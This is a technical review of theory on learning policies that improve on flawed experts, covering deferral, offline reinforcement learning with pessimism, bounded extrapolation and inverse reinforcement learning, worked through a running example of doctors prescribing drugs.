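A deferral system can keep learning after deployment, but what it learns depends on which queries it defers. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that reports a confidence level with each answer. The system either accepts the answer or queues the query for human review, and only a review reveals whether the answer was right.

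If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.25, as in the paper's experiments, then, ignoring the queue, reviews are worthwhile at any confidence level where the model is right less than 75% of the time. At one level it is right 60% of the time, so the system should always ask for a review there. A greedy system relies on the share of reviewed answers that were right so far. If the first reviewed answer is right, which happens 60% of the time, that share is 100% and the system stops asking. It then gets no more labels at that level to correct its estimate, and its average loss on each later query there is 0.15 higher than if it had asked.

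Saketos and colleagues' method instead uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. With the same costs and 100,000 queries, it would stop asking only after 49 correct answers in a row. They prove that, with K confidence levels, its regret over T queries grows at most like √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. When every level's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold for asking, the regret grows only as log T.

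Proofs about deferring to human experts assume that the experts are always right. If the experts share a mistake, they mark the model's answer as correct when it repeats the mistake and as wrong when it avoids it. The system then measures agreement with the experts rather than accuracy, and asking them more often increases its confidence in the wrong answer.

The same team that proved the bound for several experts has also studied how to correct an expert. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, consider predictions of a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. The system has its own prediction h and can pay for an expert's answer M. Before it sees the answer, it fixes a correction Δ, and its final prediction is

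$$\hat Y=M+\Delta(M-h).$$

Once the bias is corrected, a forecaster who is always three degrees too warm is as useful as a perfect one. In one of their examples, the outcome is either 0.3 or −0.3, and the system's own prediction is always 0, which gives an average squared error of 0.09. The expert's answer is too high by an amount between 0.1 and 0.3 that depends on a known quantity. When it is too high by 0.3, the uncorrected answer also has a squared error of 0.09, so it isn't worth asking for, but the corrected answer has no error.

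The system must decide whether an expert is worth asking while it is still learning to correct that expert's answers, and early errors in the correction can make a useful expert look worthless. Montreuil and colleagues' method allows for those errors when it decides. Its regret over T rounds, relative to a system that knows the best correction and the best time to ask, is of order √T log(T + 1), so its average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that linear models describe both the best corrections and the errors that remain after correction.

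This method works well on shared, repeated mistakes because a stable error is easy to learn. The method could correct the doctors' treatment of the 40 patients if it had the feedback that the theorem requires. The theorem assumes that the system sees the outcome after every round, whether or not it asked the expert, and that asking doesn't change the outcome. Weather forecasting gives this kind of feedback, because once tomorrow's temperature is known, the system can calculate the error of every possible forecast, including those that nobody made.

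A patient's record shows only what happened on the drug the doctor chose. The doctors never gave the newer drug to any similar patient, so the system cannot learn the correction from the records unless the analyst already knows that exactly one of the two drugs works for each patient.

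## Proofs about improving on the expert from recorded outcomes

Where experts' choices varied, an algorithm can use recorded outcomes to do better than the experts did. In the earlier group of 100 similar patients, an algorithm that copies the doctors' most common choice gives everyone the older drug, which cures about 50. An algorithm that compares outcomes gives everyone the newer drug, which cures about 75 if there are no hidden confounders.

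In *offline reinforcement learning*, an algorithm learns a policy from recorded actions and rewards without trying anything new. When a task has several steps, it can combine the good parts of different runs. Suppose a two-day treatment earns a point for each right dose, and the patient's file looks the same on the second morning whatever happened on the first. One doctor always gets only the first dose right, and another only the second. Every recorded run earns one point, so copying the best runs also earns one point. An algorithm that learns which dose worked on each day earns two. If both doctors always gave the same wrong second dose, the records would not contain a better one.

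### Pessimism

Choosing the action with the best recorded average is risky when some actions have few records. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give an example in which the best action always earns 0.5 and the others succeed a quarter of the time. If one of the others was tried only once and succeeded, it has a perfect average, so the method chooses it. They prove that this method can earn almost 0.3 less than the best action on average, even when over 90% of the records show the best action.

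Their remedy is *pessimism*, which scores each action by a low estimate of its reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, A possible actions and N records, of which N(a) show action a, the score is

$$\hat r(a)-\sqrt{\frac{\log(2AN)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the recorded average. An action that nobody tried gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, for a score of −1. The table applies this rule to three sets of records.

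| Patients on older / newer drug | Average on each | Score of each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.36 | Newer |
| 32 / 8 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.22 / 0.19 | Older |
| 100 / 0 | 0.50 / none | 0.33 / −1 | Older |

In the second row, eight patients are too few to justify switching from the drug with the longer record. More records would change that choice, unless they were like those in the third row.

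With unlimited data, the penalty on every tried action disappears. An untried action still gets the lowest possible reward, because no data rule that value out. The experts' own average can't be lower, so without overlap a pessimistic rule either copies the experts or scores the untried action the same as their choices. Gao and colleagues' imputation is the same rule with $r^s$ as the lowest reward. For the 40 patients with the kidney condition, it scores both drugs zero. Rashidinejad and colleagues' extra penalty breaks the tie by scoring the older drug about −0.25 and the newer one −1, so the patients stay on the older drug even though it failed in all 40 attempts. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general drawback that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded choices even if their true value might be high.

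In the version for several kinds of patient, the penalty includes a constant of 2,000 under the square root, which is convenient for the proof but makes the penalty large. With 1,000 records and three kinds of patient, the penalty on a drug given to 400 patients of one kind is nearly 7. That drug then scores below −1, so the rule as printed prescribes the drug nobody has tried. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees nothing with so few records. An analyst can fix the problem by raising any tried action's score to the lowest possible reward if it falls below that.

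### The coverage coefficient

How well pessimism works depends on how often the best action appears in the records. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*, C*. For a single decision, if the records contain the same mix of cases as the future, C* is 1 divided by the best action's lowest propensity across the kinds of case. In the group of 100 patients, the newer drug has propensity 0.2, so C* is 5. For the 40 patients, C* is infinite. If the experts always choose the best action, C* is 1. Over many steps, each pair of a situation and an action has a ratio of how often the best policy would produce that pair to how often it appears in the records. C* is the largest of these ratios.

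With S kinds of case, where S is at least two, the pessimistic rule's average loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case. Take ten kinds of case and 10,000 records, and ignore constants. The bound is 0.001 if C* is 1 and about 0.064 if C* is 5. A hundred times as many records divides the first figure by 100 and the second by about ten.

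With only one kind of case, simple imitation can be better still. If the experts take the best action 80% of the time, the chance that another action is the most common in the records falls exponentially with the number of records, and is below one in a billion for 100 records. If they take the best action less than half the time, copying the most common choice can fail with any number of records, as it does for the 100 patients. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of their penalty is optimal both above and below half.

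An analyst can't determine C* from the records, because its value depends on which action is best. The same pattern of recorded actions can come from experts who always make the right choice, in which case C* is 1, or from experts who always make the wrong one, in which case it is infinite.

The theory still gives a guarantee in the second case, because the pessimistic rule can do nearly as well as any policy that the records cover, even if that policy is not optimal. For the 1,000 patients, the best covered policy falls short of the best possible one by δ, so the learned policy's regret is at most 0.04 plus an error that shrinks as records accumulate. Imputing the low reward gave the same bound.

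Later bounds require fewer records but still require coverage. For long-running decisions, Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound on the number of records needed grows with the fifth power of the horizon. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) cites a later optimal result that grows with the third power and uses a clipped coefficient, which is never larger than C*. At a horizon of 100, the lower power reduces the bound by a factor of about 10,000. A 2025 review, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, gives the matching optimal rate for runs of fixed length, which also depends on C*.

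According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), the loss falls even faster, in proportion to 1/n, when the objective penalizes departures from a reference policy. However, the proof of that rate assumed records that cover every policy under consideration. Another survey, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), explains that pessimism can work with less coverage because its guarantee depends only on how much it underestimates the best policy. If that policy takes an action never tried in the records, the underestimate does not shrink as more records are added.

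### When outcomes beat copying

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare pessimistic learning with plain cloning in tasks where a whole run earns at most one point. With S states, horizon H and N recorded steps, their bounds on the regret are of order

$$\text{cloning: }\;\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N},\qquad \text{pessimistic learning: }\;\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}}+\frac{C^*SH}{N}.$$

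The first term in the cloning bound comes from the experts' own mistakes and doesn't shrink with more data. With 50 states, a horizon of 100, a million recorded steps and a C* of 1.01, the bound is about 0.5 for cloning and 0.08 for pessimistic learning. If C* is exactly 1, the cloning bound falls to 0.005, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on its order of magnitude in the worst case. Rewards don't help in that case, because the only losses come from states missing from the records.

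The factor of H in SH/N appears partly because N counts steps rather than runs. A million steps make 10,000 runs of 100 steps, and SH/N is the number of states divided by the number of runs. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' later finding that cloning's error need not grow with the horizon. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes that finding as a reassessment of the apparent gap between cloning and methods that query the expert.

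Kumar and colleagues identify three situations in which offline reinforcement learning should do better:

- Only a few states are critical. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, and recorded rewards are enough to identify acceptable ones, whereas at a narrow doorway it must do exactly what the expert did.
- Runs start from different states in deployment than in the records.
- The task is long and the expert's behaviour is noisy enough to show what happens after a mistake.

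Their proof for critical states assumes that the records show every action in every state several times, so it excludes the agreement region. The theorem for noisy data bounds the regret by a multiple of √H, compared with H for cloning, but this is uninformative because a run earns at most one point, so the regret could not reach √H anyway. Other choices of the theorem's coverage parameter give usable bounds. In the example above, if every step that matters makes up at least 1% of the records, the bound is about 0.2, still far above the 0.005 for cloning an optimal expert.

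The experiments give stronger support for noisy data. On three simulated robot tasks, policies cloned from expert runs succeeded 15% to 33% of the time. A pessimistic algorithm reached 24% to 52% with the same runs and careful tuning, and 86% to 92% with an equal amount of noisy data, including failed attempts. Without tuning, however, the algorithm often did no better than cloning, and on a simulated door-opening task with human demonstrations, cloning succeeded 86% of the time and the tuned algorithm 79%.

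An expert who occasionally slips can therefore be a better teacher than one who never varies, because the slips show what the alternatives earn.

Even when the records contain better actions, a penalty for departing from the experts can keep a learner from using them. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests three forms of this penalty on a problem where an action is a point on a plane and the best action is (0, 0). Most of the 10,000 recorded actions are near (2, 2), and only a few dozen are near the best one. Under all three penalties, the learned policy chose actions between the best one and the main cluster of recorded ones.

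### Restricting choices or predicting rewards

To override the experts where they all agree, an analyst needs an assumption about actions that nobody tried. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three approaches, including the restriction described earlier, which allows only actions the experts sometimes took. Another approach trains a regression model on the recorded rewards and uses it to predict rewards for the untried actions.

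The third approach limits how often a policy can choose untried actions. With a cap of 0.04, a policy can switch at most 40 of the 1,000 patients to an untried treatment. If recovery is scored 1 and failure 0, the missing outcomes can bias the policy's estimated value by at most 0.04. The cap limits the damage from a bad guess, but it doesn't help the analyst find the 40 patients who need the newer drug.

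Sachdeva and colleagues tested the methods on images and credit-card records. Restricting actions did poorly, and they suspect that it often removed the best ones. Predicting rewards with a regression model mostly worked better than assuming the lowest reward. When they hid some of the input features from the model, the methods that relied on it became much worse, while the cap, which uses no such model, was unaffected. They recommend the cap for practical use. Regression presumably worked well because the records showed the right action for similar images. If every doctor mishandles a condition, the records may contain no similar patients who were treated correctly.

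Another option, from research described in *DOLCE*, is to study policies that shift the experts' propensities instead of replacing their choices. For example, tripling the odds of the newer drug would raise its propensity in the group of 100 from 0.2 to 0.43 and the recovery rate from 0.55 to about 0.61. The analyst can estimate this without outcomes that were never recorded. But tripling odds of zero leaves them at zero, so the 400 patients would get the same treatment as before.

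### Bounded extrapolation

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, study fixed rules, under which no case has overlap. They use partial identification to limit what the untried action could earn. One version assumes that an action's average reward changes by at most λ for each unit of distance between cases, where the distance measures how different two patients' files are. If m(a,x′) is the recorded average for action a on cases of kind x′, its reward on cases of kind x is at least

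$$L(a,x)=\max_{x'}\big[m(a,x')-\lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\big],$$

where the maximum runs over the kinds of case that received a. The analyst then picks the policy with the best worst-case value. This is still pessimism, but the worst case is now less extreme than the lowest possible reward.

Suppose the newer drug cures 70% of patients in a neighbouring group. Its recovery rate changes by at most 10 percentage points per unit of distance. In the group the analyst cares about, every doctor prescribes the older drug, which cures 50%.

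| Distance from the neighbouring group | Possible rate on newer drug | Rate on older drug | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5 | Newer |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.5 | Older |

At distance 1, the newer drug is better even in the worst case, so the analyst is justified in overriding the doctors. At distance 3, the newer drug might cure only 40% of patients, so the analyst keeps the older one. The analyst can override the doctors at any distance below (0.7 − 0.5)/λ, which is 2 here.

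The criterion is cautious. At distance 3 it keeps the existing rule's choice, although switching could lose 0.1 or gain 0.5 and a planner who minimised the largest possible regret would switch. Ben-Michael and colleagues choose this stricter criterion because it limits how much worse the new policy can be than the existing rule. If their assumption about the rewards is correct and the existing rule is among the candidates, then with unlimited data the new policy is never worse. With a finite sample, there is a high probability that it is worse by no more than an error that shrinks as the sample grows.

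They also show that the loss compared with the best candidate is at most the width of the possible range, averaged over the cases where a policy could depart from the existing rule. At distance 3 the width is 0.6, slightly more than the 0.5 the analyst could actually lose. If the analyst assumes nothing about the untried action, the width is 1.

Sampling error makes the rule more cautious. If the 70% came from only 50 patients, a 95% confidence interval would reach down to about 0.57. The lower limit at distance 1 would then be 0.47, and the analyst would keep the older drug. The method likewise replaces the recorded average with the lower end of a confidence interval, but its intervals must be wider because they have to hold for all groups at once.

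Choosing λ is hard because the records can't show how quickly the newer drug's effect changes among patients who never received it. If the true figure is 0.25 instead of 0.1, the drug might cure only 45% at distance 1, and overriding the doctors would make things worse. The worse the experts' recorded results, the less the analyst has to assume. The older drug cures none of the 40 patients with the kidney condition, so with λ at 0.1 the neighbouring group's results would justify switching them to the newer drug at any distance below 7. But smoothness would be a false assumption between these 40 patients and the other 360, because the newer drug cures all of the 40 and none of the 360, and their files may differ by a single entry.

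Other assumptions about the rewards work the same way. Suppose doctors give the newer drug only to patients with both of two traits. Among the other patients, the older drug cures 50% of those with neither trait, 60% of those with only the first and 70% of those with only the second. If the effects of the traits add up, the older drug would cure 80% of patients with both. The analyst's policy should therefore give these patients the older drug if the newer one cures fewer than 80% of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that without this assumption, the analyst can't learn any policy except the existing one.

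These methods capture varying shares of the possible gain. In a simulation, one action was always better, but the existing rule used it only when a covariate was at level 10 or higher. The safe policy used it from level 4 and improved the average outcome by 2.5%, out of a possible 4.2%. When applied to a risk score that American judges use before trial, the method classified more people as low-risk if the assumed harm of a new violent offence was low enough, and kept the existing score if that harm was high.

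Some newer work on safe improvement assumes easier data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) shows how an algorithm that can decline to decide yields improved policies, but it requires every propensity to be at least a known distance from 0 and 1. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) first develops its guarantees for experiments that assign each treatment half the time, then generalises them.

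### Cases on either side of a threshold

Experts who always follow the same cut-off also leave some evidence about the option they didn't choose. Suppose every doctor prescribes the newer drug if a blood marker is 50 or more and the older drug otherwise. Just below the cut-off, 60% of patients recover on the older drug, and just above it, 70% recover on the newer one. If each drug's recovery rate changes smoothly with the marker, the newer drug's recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher at the cut-off.

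This can reveal a mistake that all the doctors share. If recovery rates vary smoothly, the two drugs perform equally well at the best threshold, since otherwise moving it slightly would improve recovery. A difference of 0.10 in favour of the newer drug at the doctors' threshold therefore means that their threshold is too high, even though no two doctors ever disagreed about a patient.

Narita and colleagues turn the comparison into a general method. For each case, they average the existing rule's probability of taking each action over a small neighbourhood of similar cases. Far from the threshold this average is 0 or 1, but at the threshold it is one half for each drug. They estimate the difference in outcomes between two actions from cases where the rule takes both actions within the neighbourhood.

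Using that difference elsewhere requires the much stronger assumption that it is the same for every case. The analyst could then predict that giving the newer drug to another 200 of 1,000 patients would raise the average recovery rate by 0.02. Without the assumption, the estimate is valid only at the threshold, which may be enough for judging a small change to the rule. The assumption is badly wrong for the 400 patients, since the newer drug raises the recovery rate from 0 to 1 for the 40 and lowers it from 1 to 0 for the other 360.

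The method also requires a rule that the analyst knows and can run on invented cases, so it suits companies that make decisions by algorithm better than it suits hospitals. Narita and colleagues applied it to an online marketplace whose software decided which customers received coupons. They predicted that offering coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost.

### Adding a little exploration

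A hospital can also try the newer drug on some new patients. Douglas and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, describe a standard design that mixes the existing policy with uniformly random choices and requires the mixture to earn at least a set share of the existing policy's reward. Suppose the older drug cures 90% of a group of 400 identical-looking patients, and the hospital insists on keeping at least 95% of those recoveries even if the newer drug cures nobody. It can then choose the drug by coin toss for 10% of the patients, so about 20 patients receive the newer drug. This raises the newer drug's propensity from 0 to 0.05, and C* for this group is at most 20.

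Exploration does less harm where the experts' results are poor. Trying the newer drug on ten new patients with the same kidney condition as the 40 would sacrifice no recoveries, because the older drug never works for them. Even if the newer drug cured only 30% of such patients, the chance that none of the ten would recover is under 3%.

Tran-The and colleagues use old records to decide which actions still need trials. Learning about K actions from scratch over T new cases costs a total regret of order √(KT). If the records have already determined the rewards of L actions to within ε, and the algorithm needs T′ trials of the others, the regret is of order

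$$\varepsilon\,(T-T')+\sqrt{(K-L)\,T'}.$$

With ten actions and 10,000 cases, learning from scratch gives about 316, ignoring constants. If the records already cover eight of the actions to within 0.001 and the other two need 2,000 trials, the total is about 71.

The saving depends on assuming that each action's reward is a linear function of the details in the file. If an action has enough varied records, the algorithm then treats its reward as known for every kind of patient, including kinds that never received it. In the running example, many of the 600 patients took the newer drug, so the algorithm could treat that drug's reward as known and run no trials on patients with the kidney condition. Those patients would get the right drug only if the linear function fitted to the other patients happened to predict which drug was right for them.

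## Proofs about inferring what the expert was trying to do

An analyst can also use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function that could explain the expert's recorded decisions and then computes the best policy for that reward. This policy is meant to pursue the expert's aim without repeating the mistakes. The inferred reward is also useful in a new setting, such as a hospital with different drugs, where there are no expert decisions to copy.

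Inverse reinforcement learning infers what the results of actions are worth to the expert. The analyst usually knows what each action leads to, or can find out by trying it. In the earlier examples, the analyst instead knew that a recovery was worth 1 but didn't know what the newer drug would do for the 40 patients with the kidney condition.

### A mistake that looks like a preference

To infer an aim, the analyst needs a model of how aims produce choices. The usual one is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. For two drugs, the model implies

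$$r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})},$$

where β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action.

For patients with the kidney condition, the newer drug's true advantage is 1. Suppose β is 2 and the analyst considers advantages between −1 and 1. If doctors give the newer drug to 80% of these patients, the inferred advantage is 0.69. This is too low but has the right sign, so the best policy for the inferred reward gives all of them the newer drug and does better than the doctors. If doctors never give it, the inferred advantage is −1, the strongest preference for the older drug that the analyst allows, because a mistake made every time produces the same data as a firm preference.

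The doctors' choices for the other 360 patients can help if the same reward has to fit all 400 choices. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a patient recovers. The doctors chose the drug that works for 90% of the patients, so the inferred value of a recovery is positive. The best policy for that reward gives the newer drug to the 40, which avoids the doctors' regret of 0.04.

But the analyst might also let the reward include a penalty for giving the newer drug to people with kidney conditions. This reward can explain all 400 choices almost perfectly, whereas the reward that counts only recoveries gives them a joint probability of about e⁻¹³⁰. An analyst who picks the reward that makes the records most probable will therefore pick the one with the penalty, and the best policy under that reward copies the doctors. The penalty could even reflect a real concern, for instance if the newer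 drug had a side effect that such patients dread.

### Many aims fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward paired with a decision rule that turns the reward into behaviour. It proves that any reward fits any behaviour if the analyst may choose the decision rule freely. The proof takes one line, because a decision rule can ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation.

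Each pair in the table predicts exactly what the doctors did with the 400 patients. Regret is again the average loss over all 1,000 patients, counted in recoveries.

| Doctors' aim | Decision rule | Best policy for that aim | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Best choice, except with the kidney condition | Newer drug for the 40 only | 0 |
| To prescribe what they do prescribe | Always the best choice | Older drug for all | 0.04 |
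| To avoid what they do prescribe | Always the worst choice | Newer drug for all | 0.36 |
| To prevent recovery | Worst choice, except with the kidney condition | Newer drug for the 360 only | 0.40 |
| None | Fixed habit | Any | 0 to 0.40 |

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, who studied learners that see a corrupted reward. For any policy the analyst adopts, there is a reward under which the policy's regret is at least half the largest possible. For example, with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, and choosing by coin toss guarantees a regret of at most 1.

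When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Adding a short instruction to apply the decision rule to the reward makes any such program output the behaviour instead. Another short instruction turns the behaviour into the "fixed habit" pair, or into the pair in which doctors aim to prescribe what they do prescribe. The shortest programs for these pairs are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the decision rule also takes only a short instruction, so the pair in which doctors want to cure patients is about as complex as the one in which they want to prevent recovery.

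The length of these instructions depends on the programming language, and the propositions assume a reasonable one. The exact length matters because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the minus signs made the reversed pair ten bits longer than the sensible pair, the reversed pair would start out about 1,000 times less probable. The proof doesn't establish how large the difference is, or even which pair is longer.

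Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. They argue that a sensible pair has to encode many details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method despite a long search. These are good reasons to think that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. If people pursue aims imperfectly, the shortest way to describe their behaviour might be to describe the aims and the imperfections. Even then, the other pairs would take only slightly longer to describe.

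### What modest assumptions restore

Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few *normative assumptions*, about what people value or how they go wrong, could let an analyst infer the rest from data. The analyst can't derive these assumptions from behaviour alone.

We can apply this to the table. If we first assume that doctors have some aim and achieve it more often than not, we can rule out three explanations. A fixed habit has no aim, doctors would never achieve the aim of avoiding what they prescribe, and they would achieve the aim of preventing recovery for only 10% of the 400 patients. Doctors could still be aiming either to cure patients or to prescribe what they do prescribe. To exclude the second aim, the analyst has to assume that doctors care about outcomes and not about prescriptions as such. Even this isn't enough if the outcomes can include a side effect that matters only to patients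 with kidney conditions. To correct the prescriptions for the 40, the analyst has to assume that doctors had no good reason to treat those patients differently, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

A wrong assumption about the expert's errors can also impair inference. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several kinds of irrational behaviour in random decision problems and a driving task. They compared inference that used the correct kind of irrationality with inference that always assumed noisy rationality. Using the wrong model impaired inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to the only reward within view. An analyst who assumes the person also saw a more distant reward will conclude that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one.

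*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports another of Chan and colleagues' findings, that an expert with a known irrationality can reveal more about their goals than a perfect one. For example, a perfect expert's choices between two drugs show which is better but not by how much. If an expert errs more often when the difference is small, how often they err also shows its size. The paper also reports that Shah and colleagues found it difficult, without prior knowledge, to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks.

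### At least as good as the expert

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire proved a guarantee that doesn't require the analyst to identify the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. The analyst therefore has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad.

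For a policy ψ, write μ(ψ) for the list of its average feature totals over a run, and $\mu_E$ for the expert's list. With w for the weights, the best guaranteed improvement on the expert is

$$v^*=\max_\psi\,\min_w\,\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

This is a game in which the analyst picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. Syed and Schapire's theorem states that, with enough recorded runs and computation, their algorithm's policy satisfies

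$$V(\psi)\;\ge\;V_E+v^*-\varepsilon$$

with high probability. The improvement v* is never negative. By a classic theorem about such games, its value stays the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The analyst can then choose the best policy for those weights, which must be at least as good as the expert's.

In the following example, doctors run a 100-day treatment and the features are days well and days free of side effects.

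| Policy | Days well | Days free of side effects |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors' | 60 | 70 |
| P | 80 | 66 |
| Q | 60 | 86 |
| P for 40% of patients, Q for 60% | 68 | 78 |

If P and Q are the only alternatives, the mixture in the last row is the analyst's best choice, and v* is 8. The mixture beats the doctors by 8 points for any weights, but it may not be the best policy for the true weights. If only days well count, the doctors' regret compared with P is 20 points and the mixture's is 12.

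An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng also matches the expert's feature totals, but it guarantees a policy that is neither much worse nor much better than the expert's. Syed and Schapire's improvement comes entirely from knowing the sign of each feature's weight. An analyst who doesn't know the signs can include each feature twice, once with a minus sign. Any gain on a feature is then a loss on its negative, so v* is 0, and the only way to avoid a loss is to match the expert on every feature.

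Even with known signs, v* can be 0. If recovery is the only feature, the algorithm gives the newer drug to the 40 patients regardless of what the doctors did. But suppose avoiding a side effect is a second feature, and the newer drug always causes that side effect. On the 400 patients, every additional recovery then comes with an additional side effect, so v* is 0 and the theorem guarantees no improvement.

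The number of recorded runs the theorem requires grows slowly with the number of features. For an error of 3% of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, about 120,000 runs are enough with ten features and about 212,000 with 1,000 features, provided the algorithm's other approximations are exact.

### Several experts of known quality

When the signs of the features are unknown, experts of different skill can help narrow down the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one expert is optimal and that the analyst knows an upper limit ξ on how much each of the others loses. It characterises the *feasible set*, the set of all rewards consistent with these assumptions.

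For a single decision, their result limits how much worse an action the optimal expert never takes could be than the one that expert chooses. If another expert takes that action with probability π and loses at most ξ on average, the action is at most ξ/π worse. Suppose a specialist, whom the analyst knows to be right, always prescribes the older drug. Judging from the specialist's choices alone, the newer drug could be worse by anything from 0 to 1 recoveries per patient. A trainee prescribes the newer drug to 20% of the same patients and loses at most 0.05 recoveries per patient, averaged over all of them. The newer drug is then worse by at most 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 recoveries per patient. When decisions are made in sequence, the limit also depends on how often the trainee reaches the situation where the choice arises.

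Poiani and colleagues also show that an expert who acts exactly like the optimal one adds no information. This applies to the example of the 40 patients. If the analyst takes any one of the doctors to be optimal, every reward in the feasible set ranks the older drug at least as high as the newer one. The true reward isn't in the set, and adding more doctors who agree doesn't change that.

Their sampling theorems concern how accurately an analyst can estimate the feasible set, not the regret of a learned policy. In the worst case, the extra experts make estimation no easier and can make it harder, especially if they choose at random among many actions. The simple method of sampling every action in every situation equally often is close to the best possible when the extra experts are near enough to optimal. But even a perfectly estimated set contains the reward that is zero everywhere, under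 which every policy is optimal, so the analyst still needs a way to choose one reward from the set.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

Hong and colleagues ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one if the analyst's model of the expert is slightly wrong. They measure the model's error by the *KL divergence*, which is how much higher the log-probability of the expert's action is, on average, under the true behaviour than under the model.

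Their first theorem is a negative result for continuous actions, such as doses. For any model and dataset, there is a possible expert whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs an expert who is strongly drawn to tiny ranges around the recorded doses. Hong and colleagues consider such an expert unlikely in practice, and the construction doesn't apply to a choice between two drugs.

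Their second theorem gives an upper bound. Write θ* for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, π* for the expert's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ for the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi\big),$$

with the divergence taken at the true reward and averaged over the situations the expert reaches. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity: as the reward parameters vary, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards by at least c everywhere. Hong and colleagues require this of both the expert's behaviour and the model. They also give a simple navigation problem in which it fails, because moving up is the best action when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

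A doctor who would prescribe the older drug whatever the true reward violates the assumption, because the probability of that choice has no curvature. With unlimited data, however, a shorter argument requires only the model to be log-concave. The inferred parameters give the recorded actions the highest average log-probability that the model allows, and no model can give them a higher average than the true behaviour does. The average under the inferred parameters therefore exceeds the average under the true ones by at most the KL divergence, and the curvature c converts this difference into a bound on the distance between the two sets of parameters.

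The bound is informative about slips but not about a consistent mistake. The table uses the example of the patients with the kidney condition again, with β = 2, a true advantage of 1 for the newer drug, and inferred advantages limited to the range −1 to 1. For this model, c is about 0.42.

| How often doctors choose the newer drug | Inferred advantage | Squared error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88%, as the model predicts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
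| 80% | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Never | −1 | 4 | 10.1 |

In the last row the inferred reward is as wrong as it can be, and the bound exceeds the largest possible error.

Hong and colleagues bound the divergence for two biases, a false belief about what actions lead to and a tendency to undervalue the future. In both cases the divergence grows at most in proportion to the bias, but the constants are large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and an expert who discounts each further step by 10% but is modeled as discounting it by 2%, the upper bound is 160.

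Their experiments gave more encouraging results than these constants suggest. In three grid worlds and a simulated moon-landing game, the reward error shrank as the model got closer to the simulated expert's behaviour. They saw the same pattern with a policy cloned from ten people who played the landing game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. In each test, though, the analyst had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

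These results concern the error in the inferred reward, not the regret of the policy that optimises it. If the inferred reward is within η of the true one for every action in every situation, the regret over H steps is at most 2ηH. Over 100 days with an error of 0.01, the regret is at most 2 points. This guarantee doesn't hold if the error is only known to be small on average in the situations the expert reached.

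### More demonstrations of the same mistake

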